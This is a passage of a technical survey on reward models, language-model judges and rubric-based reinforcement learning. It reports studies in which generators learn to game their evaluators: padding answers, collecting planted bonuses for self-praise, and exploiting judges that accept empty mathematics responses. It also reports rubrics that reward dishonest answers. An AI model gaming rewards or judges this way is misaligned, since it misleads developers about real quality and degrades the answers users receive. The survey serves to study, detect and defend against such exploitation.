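Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the generator. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either of them with C. DPO's objective requires only that A and B have equal implied rewards. A generator that writes A half the time and B half the time satisfies it perfectly, but so does one that writes C nearly every time. Nearly all the answers a generator could write are like C, because real datasets cover only a minute fraction of them.

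### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a generator also requires clear differences between the scores of the outputs the generator itself writes, which accuracy does not measure.

Suppose a reward model scores four melodies −1, 0, 0.01 and 1, and this order is correct, so its accuracy is 100%. One generator writes only the two middle melodies, each half the time, so its scores are 0 and 0.01. Reinforcement learning raises an output's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average, and here the difference is tiny. A second generator writes only the worst and best melodies, each half the time, and gets a very clear signal from the same reward model because its scores are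 −1 and 1.

The variance of the scores over the generator's own outputs is 0.000025 for the first generator and 1 for the second. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. Other things being equal, a variance 40,000 times smaller multiplies this minimum time by about 34. Multiplying every score by a hundred would raise the variance without making the reward model more informative, so Razin and colleagues put scores on a common scale before comparing them.

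A less accurate reward model can therefore produce faster improvement. One that misranked the best melody but scored the middle two −0.5 and 0.5 would be more useful to the first generator. In the paper's extreme case, a generator improves more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The proof assumes a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. But experiments with real language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the same conclusion, and training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the reference reward.

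Low variance in a reward model's scores is a mild form of saturation, and it depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. A reward model that clearly separated last year's outputs may score this year's almost equally. Accuracy still matters, because a clear signal in the wrong direction leads to overoptimisation sooner. Rafailov and colleagues also found accuracy to be a poor guide, with no discernible relationship between the accuracy of the implied rewards and the quality of the summaries among models of the same size.

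### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but couldn't fit a clean formula to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They treat optimisation as picking the best from a large number of answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected gain then can't exceed

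σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and setting N = 2pM gives the part with M. The KL divergence sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies.

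For example, if p is 0.01, 3,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 support at most 4.2. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by about 45%. The useful amount of KL divergence rises from about 4 nats to about 9. Optimising beyond that risks a decline with no prospect of a larger gain.

If a reward model made the best possible use of its data, the formula would describe a plateau, not a fall. Each score would be the best estimate of an answer's quality given the comparisons, so the expected proxy score and the expected quality would be equal for any generator, and optimising harder could never lower expected quality. A fall therefore means that the reward model's estimates are systematically wrong as well as incomplete.

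Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best reference score from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, against 80.3% for one based on √M. However, a curve based on ln M accounted for 99.0%, too close to the √(ln M) result to tell which fits better. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models when the labels had no noise.

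The results clearly show diminishing returns, but the experiment's design makes the exact formula less certain. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. No people supplied labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from an existing generator rather than training one.

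### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that the penalty didn't change the reference score at a given KL divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated the improvement by more. The researchers saw signs that this result might depend on their training settings, so it may not hold generally.

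If a penalty works like early stopping, its strength determines where on the curve the generator ends up. In the illustrative table, a strong penalty that keeps the generator at d = 1 and a weak one that lets it reach d = 3 both give a gain of 0.75. A developer who sees only the proxy score will prefer the weak penalty, although it leads to nine times the KL divergence for the same gain.

Early stopping needs a reference score for the same reason. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, models with weak penalties did best after training on about a quarter of the data and then got worse. A single pass through the whole dataset, normally a cautious choice, would have gone well past the peak. Developers can look for the peak by having people judge samples at intervals during training. If the real curve is as flat near the top as the illustrative one, they don't need to find the peak exactly.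 But stopping at the right moment only gets the best result the reward model allows, so doing better requires a better reward model.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting weights. Developers can average the models' scores, or use the lowest score so that an output scores well only if every model rates it highly. If three reward models give a strange answer scores of 3, 0.5 and 0, the average is about 1.2 and the lowest score is 0. Disagreement is often a sign that an answer is unlike anything in the training data, so using the lowest score reduces the generator's reward for unfamiliar answers.

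The benefit of averaging an ensemble of reward models depends on how much their mistakes differ. Suppose each of five models makes errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation to 0.45. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, it falls only to 0.92, and it can't fall below 0.89 however many models are added.

Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help to reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward) without eliminating it. Shared errors are a likely reason that some reward hacking remains. For example, reward models trained on the same comparisons may all learn that longer answers are better, and so all score padded answers too highly. Correcting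 that error takes new judgements, such as people's comparisons of the padded answers that the optimised generator now writes.

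## Do language-model judges and written rubrics hold up better?

A reward model returns a single number, so a developer can't see that a padded answer scored well because it was long. The developer can instead give a language model a written rubric and have it judge each criterion separately. The rubric resembles the melody checklist, but each prompt can have its own list, and the judge can assess criteria that no simple program could check, such as whether an answer explains a risk clearly.

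Rubrics can improve training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that reported relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark from rubric-based rewards, compared with rewards based on a judge's overall rating. But if the rubric and judge stay the same during training, together they are still a fixed evaluator that a generator can learn to exploit.

### From criteria to a reward

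Someone, often another language model, writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight. The weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge then marks whether the answer does each thing, and a program calculates the reward, ignoring minus signs when it adds up the weights:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

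Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. A hypothetical rubric gives 5 points for the usual age range, 3 for the peak age, 2 for the cause, and −2 for unrequested treatment advice. An answer that gives the range and the cause but not the peak age, and earns 2 points for avoiding treatment advice, scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12, or 0.75.

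The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes several answers, often eight or 16, to the same prompt. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so.

Real rubrics can be much longer. Medical prompts in RubricHub, a public collection, have about 30 criteria on average. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints RubricHub's 16-criterion rubric for the question about nursemaid's elbow. Two criteria reward brevity or focus, and the other 14 reward particular content or formatting. One of those 14 requires each of two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice.

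### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A judge can give credit for a criterion that an answer doesn't meet, or it can mark every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as whether the answer's additional claims are true. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. They checked both judges against a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers Qwen wrote before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and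 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Field | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
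| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

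The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion. In the second, the judge credited a point the answer never stated. In the third, the judge accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models.

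If such different judges fail in the same ways, the panel may share some of their faults. It would then have accepted some undeserved credits, and the true rates would be higher than those in the table. If the panel was too strict, the table's rates would be too high, but this is less likely because all three members had to reject a credit for it to count as undeserved. The panel members also agreed with human experts about as well as experts in similar studies agree with one another.

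Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no reference judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the generator learns to write what rubrics reward. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weaker judge it gave no sign that training should stop.

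A better judge did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After the generator's medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained generator's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

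About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something was absent. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, but they met a slightly smaller share of the second kind. They also became much longer and contained more false claims. The imbalance in the rubrics may be hard to avoid, because listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

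The same models gave both verdicts, so differences between judges can't explain the reversal. However, no doctors compared the answers, and the three language models might make the same medical errors. The verdict on length is less open to this doubt because the panel preferred the shorter answers, while *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of language-model judges.

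### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a generator is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced one bias at a time. Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against rubrics. It also checked each answer for one chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. The four features were certain words, a fixed layout, a well-wishing tone and self-praise. For each feature, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in one run on instruction-following prompts and another on healthcare prompts, for eight runs in total.

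In six of the runs, the generator learned to collect the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin sooner when the feature was already common in good answers, probably because training for quality then made the feature more frequent too. In the run where it began at step 68, the odds that an answer contained the feature were about the same for good and bad answers early in training, while in the run where it began at step 478, the odds for good answers were about half those for bad ones.

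On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a generator trained without any bonus scored 33.3. The three generators that had exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3, so exploitation lowered scores by more than training had raised them. The damage was smaller on HealthBench, where two of those three still beat the untrained model.

The reference score was the training judge's score without the bonus. This works well for detecting when a generator discovers the planted bias, because the judge's other faults affect both scores equally. But it can't measure how much harm those other faults do, and the generator trained without a bonus may have exploited them too.

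A benchmark can hide the damage if its judge favors the same features that training rewarded. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, the generator that had learned to praise its own answers on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some exploiting generators did well there because of such a shared preference.

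Neither they nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same prompts for comparison. Their experiments show that rubric-based training can fail in much the same way as training with a reward model, but not whether it fails less often.

### An accurate judge can be a worse source of reward

Razin and colleagues had already found that an accurate reward model can still work poorly for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether this also happens with judges that write out their verdicts, using creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

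The researchers started with pairs of stories posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs to predict the winner, and its predictions matched the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They used this model as the reference for the rest of the study. It labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs, which they used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

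They trained two kinds of judge at each size. An answer-only judge names the better story straight away and learns from examples of correct verdicts. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning first and learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts. At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judge did on pairs of human stories.

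The researchers then used the judges to train generators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A generator wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the generator was trained on the result with DPO. The program discarded a pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. The reference model also compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

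| Generator size | Judge size | Answer-only judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
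| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate, answer-only judge produced the better generator in seven of the eight settings, though only five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover uncertainty in the comparisons but not variation between training runs. Generators trained by thinking judges fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

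The two kinds of judge differ in how they learned and in whether they reason, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. In another experiment, the researchers compared versions of one thinking judge saved at different points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better generator than the later version with 82.3%.

Accuracy still helped. Trained judges agreed with the reference much more often than off-the-shelf ones and led to higher peaks (961 versus 476 with the answer-only format and 4-billion-parameter models). Larger judges also generally helped, even when they were larger than the generator to begin with. Larger generators reached higher peaks, but with a thinking judge they started to decline sooner. The 8-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 130, and the 4-billion one at about step 320. A more capable generator may find a judge's weaknesses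 faster, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Like the winning judges, the reference is an answer-only model from the Qwen3 family, and it supplied their training labels. It may therefore agree with them on generated stories, which differ from the human ones, for reasons unrelated to good writing. The ratings also did not penalise repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated stories from the generator trained with an answer-only judge opened with the same line.

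Raychev and colleagues ran a small check with a different, much larger judge, which preferred the answer-only generator's stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. That judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so the check was not fully independent. The experiments show that agreement with the reference on human stories was a poor guide to which judge would train a generator whose stories the reference preferred. It is still unknown whether answer-only judges lead to better stories.

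### Predicting which flaw a generator will exploit

A serious flaw in a judge doesn't matter if the generator never writes anything that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) built a forecast on this observation. They define a flaw's exposure as how often the generator triggers it multiplied by how often the judge then gives credit.

Suppose the generator writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them contain flaw A and the judge accepts 60% of those, it rewards about 3.1 answers with flaw A per step. If 0.5% contain flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of those, it rewards only about 1.2 answers with flaw B. Exposure therefore predicts that the generator will exploit A first, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank B as more dangerous.

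The experiments used mathematics problems with known answers. Seven language-model judges decided whether an answer matched the correct one, and some of them accepted responses that contained no mathematics. The researchers studied 14 kinds of such response. On its own, the generator, which had 1.5 billion parameters, produced only 19 such responses in nearly 175,000 answers, so the researchers added examples to its earlier training at several rates.

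In 12 of the 36 main runs, the generator learned to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The researchers then ran six tests with only two flaws each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components ranked the flaws differently. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the result correctly in all six. In four other runs, a rule blocked one flaw to simulate a repair, and exposure correctly predicted the next flaw in three of them.

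In one pair of judges, higher accuracy again did not prevent exploitation. The judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was developed from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the particular empty responses that this generator produced.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO weights an answer by how far its reward stands out from the rest of its group. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets a weight of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of answers, but only about 0.7 if it accepts 65%. An undeserved reward therefore has more influence on what a generator learns when the generator can rarely solve the problem.

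A program compared each final answer with the known one by fixed rules, so the reference here does not share the judges' faults. A hand check of 200 responses confirmed 195 of the program's verdicts, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. The prediction is therefore better supported than a result that relies on another language model. But it covers only one small generator, problems with whole-number answers, and flaws that Lyu and colleagues already knew about. In an open-ended task, nobody would have a complete list of flaws to measure.

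### Rubrics for questions that the evidence can't answer

A language model that writes a rubric can build the flaw into the criteria. Qin and colleagues tested this with 169 tasks that each ask for a definite conclusion the supplied documents don't support. An honest answer has to say that the support is missing. For each task they wrote a certificate, a hidden list of the claims an answer may and may not make.

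One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, so they did not support any figure. But one model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, because there were no trials. An answer that followed this faulty reasoning scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

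The researchers had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. A strong model, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A smaller model marked this answer and an honest one, and Opus 5 then checked its own answer against the certificate. A rubric failed if Opus 5's dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them.

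The failure rate ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 tasks, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks on which at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed. Rubrics that followed the hidden certificates never failed on the same tasks, so a rubric could resist these attacks if its author knew the limits of the evidence. Three of the models failed less often when told to reward faithful use of the evidence, but they still failed on 22%, 36% and 49% of the tasks.

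The failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificates. When the researchers changed only the checker for one set of 45 rubrics, keeping the attacks and marks the same, the failure rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 had also written those rubrics, and with Opus 5 as the checker, they had the lowest failure rate of any of the 11 writers' rubrics. A blind spot shared by the writer and checker could have contributed to that low rate, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

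The other two checkers also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged. This agreement is good evidence that some rubrics reward dishonest answers, although all three checkers relied on the same certificates and an audit found mistakes in some of the supporting material. It is much weaker evidence for any particular failure rate.

### Marking only part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without changing its wording. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to a prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A generator that has found a shortcut for satisfying one criterion gets no reward for it when that criterion is removed.

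The method makes the reward for narrow advantages noisier than the reward for broad ones. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept. Answer A is four points better than its group's average on one criterion, while answer B is one point better on each of four criteria. Both keep an average advantage of two points. But A gets either four points or nothing, so its standard deviation is 2, while B's is 1. The researchers suggest that the noisier reward slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they offer this as an intuition, not a proven cause.

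They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. They tested medical training on HealthBench's hardest prompts and science training on the ResearchQA benchmark. The table gives the average reference score late in training, in per cent.

| Model size and field | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
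|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2% with the full rubric, around step 240, and at 31.5% with half of the criteria dropped. A developer who could use a reference score to stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. Late in training, the judge was giving this model 98% of the available marks on the training prompts, which left little room for its scores to rise.

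Some rubrics state the same requirement twice. If the program drops each copy independently half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single runs, and scores varied in the one setting with repeats. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, dropping half of the criteria independently scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, while the full rubric scored 23.2%. The 2.8-point gain from grouping criteria is measured against the second of these runs. An earlier run with grouped criteria scored 1.1 points below the first. The gains of five to seven points in science are larger than this variation, but the smaller gains may be due to chance.

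The reference judge comes from a different company than the training judge, so it is less likely to share that judge's particular errors. It also marked the answers against different rubrics, which could reveal some of what the training rubrics left out. But it still used rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges could prefer a trained generator when they used a rubric but the original model when they didn't. Dropout changes how often each criterion counts, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

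### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor tries to find the missing criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a procedure in which language models repeatedly attack and repair a rubric before any training begins:

1. An attacker writes a poor answer that it expects to get full marks.
2. A judge marks the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks whether it really has a serious fault.
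3. If so, another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The program keeps the revision only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

In one example, the task is to name the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric checks the additional claim. The procedure stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

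The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where one answer in each pair was already marked as better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual poor answer. The repaired rubrics had hardly any more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

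They then used the rubrics to train three small models and compared the results on five measures for each model. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes by a small margin. On one benchmark, it raised the smallest model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method reached 22.8%. It raised another model's rate from 40.0% to 42.4%, while the best competing method reached 42.2%.

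The paired answers are the more independent evidence, because their labels existed before the attacks and repairs. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models, while its smaller relative GPT-4.1-mini had graded answers against the rubrics, and the two may share preferences. Every competing method used the same judges, so a shared preference would distort the ranking only if it affected some rubrics more than others. Adjusting for length and style removes two obvious ways this could happen. But the researchers did not track whether a training score diverged from a reference score, so they have only indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce exploitation.

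The attacker is also a different model from the generator that will later train on the rubric, and it may attack in ways the generator would not. If exposure predicts exploitation in open-ended tasks as it did in mathematics, the most useful repairs are to faults the generator is likely to produce. The generator's outputs also change during training. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second flaw with low initial exposure later replaced the first, so a repair made before training may not cover what the generator eventually writes.

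## Can a learned evaluator recognise work newer or better than its training examples?

Even when nobody is exploiting a learned evaluator, it can underrate good work. Suppose a reward model learns from listeners' choices between beginners' melodies. In most pairs one melody has an obvious mistake, so the model learns to lower the score for mistakes. It may then give two polished melodies nearly the same score, because its training examples didn't show what separates good melodies from excellent ones. It could score a fine blues phrase even lower, because flattened notes were usually mistakes in the beginners' melodies.

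### When every answer gets a 9

GRPO weights each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below its group's average. If all four answers in a group get a 9, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from the scores, even if one answer is brilliant and the others are only competent.

| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9.1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
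| 3, 3, 3, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lead of 0.1 the same weight as a lead of six points. This helps if the 0.1 lead reflects a real difference in quality. If it is noise, the generator learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference, so a judge whose scores almost always tie can do more harm than one whose scores always tie.

Ties can also hide the best answers even when a group gives a learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example in which six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs are ties. In GRPO, each of the six top answers gets a weight of about 0.47, and the worst gets −2.56. Training therefore teaches the generator to avoid the worst answer without favouring any of the top six over the others, so the generator can go from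 poor to decent and then stop improving.

Combining a saturated judge with another test doesn't help either. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score with the chance that a plan works when another system carries it out. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, only the chance of success affects the ranking. The judge no longer distinguishes sound reasoning from fluent but flawed reasoning, which was its purpose.

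How soon a judge's scores reach the top of the scale depends on the model and on how the question is asked. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had language models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave scores close to 10, especially the larger one. In translation, *GRRM* (2026) reports that judges often give the maximum score when they see one translation at a time. It proposes showing the judge the whole group of translations so that it can compare them. A comparison has no maximum score, but the judge still has to prefer the right answer.

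### Lesson plans with full marks

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), compared three ways of generating mathematics and science lessons for secondary schools. The simplest sent one plain request to a language model. The second passed the work through five specialised agents in turn. In the third, three agents wrote drafts and criticised one another's work, and a fourth chose the best draft. A judge gave every output full marks on two of four criteria.

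A language-model judge scored 120 lessons on a published rubric. Every lesson got 3 out of 3 both for matching its learning objectives and for active learning. Average totals for each combination of model and method ranged only from 9.9 to 10.6 out of 11.

Twenty practising teachers also rated lessons from each of the three methods. The judge gave every lesson full marks for active learning, but the teachers' scores for it differed significantly between methods. Their written comments showed a clearer difference. Teachers called the discussion method's lessons creative and liked an urban-planning theme that gave geometry a purpose. Some found the five-agent lessons generic.

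However, the teachers' scores are weak evidence that experts can do what the judge can't. Their average totals were 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05, all close to the top of the same scale, and the overall difference was not statistically significant by the main test. Agreement between teachers, corrected for chance, was about zero, although this statistic can be low when nearly all marks are high. The preference for the discussion method comes mainly from the researchers' reading of the comments.

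The rubric probably caused much of the saturation. A lesson earned 3 points on the first criterion if it clearly aligned with its objectives and directly supported them, which a competent lesson can do without being memorable. No criterion covered creativity. A better judge marking the same four items might have given the same scores.

### Why preference data may favour the familiar

An evaluator with room on its scale can still underrate unusual work if the people who supplied its training data did. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators have a "typicality bias", preferring familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before, and that text that is easy to process seems more truthful and better written.

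The researchers measure typicality by how probable a text is under a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained on preferences. They then write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log probability + noise

If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. With α at 0.2, an answer whose log probability is 5 nats lower has to be one point better in true quality to get the same reward.

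The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. If the two answers would otherwise have even chances, the more typical one would be preferred about 59% of the time.

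In four other datasets, the preferred answer also tended to be the more probable one, in about 52% to 62% of pairs depending on the dataset and base model. But these pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

Two answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. The more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, which would give people good reason to find it more helpful, so the estimated bias may partly reflect real differences in quality. The HelpSteer result also concerns answers to an assistant's users, and the bias could be larger or smaller for poems or proofs.

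A modest bias can have a large effect after training. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal generator raises each output's original probability to the power 1 + α/λ, adjusts for true quality, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a base model writes joke A 60% of the time and joke B 40% of the time, and the jokes are equally funny. If α is twice λ, the power is 3, and A's share rises to 77%. If α is ten times λ, it rises to almost 99%. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this calculation, because they use the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), not the total for the whole text.

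The reward model here could copy its annotators' preferences perfectly and still favour joke A. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more preferences of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. The paper also warns that typicality bias is one of several pressures on a generator, since training doesn't always make outputs repetitive and some models produce more variety than the data they should match.

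### Do trained judges prefer predictable stories?

If preference training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model favour predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

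The trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base models, but their judging hardly changed. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were about 24% to 25% less surprising. When the judges chose the better of two stories, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten writing prompts, but the researchers put an upper limit of about five points on the growth for the most widely separated pairs.

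Asking which story was more creative caused a different problem. The researchers had first checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained judge failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A judge that rewards scrambled text would be useless for training a writer, even if such text is perhaps creative in the sense of being unexpected.

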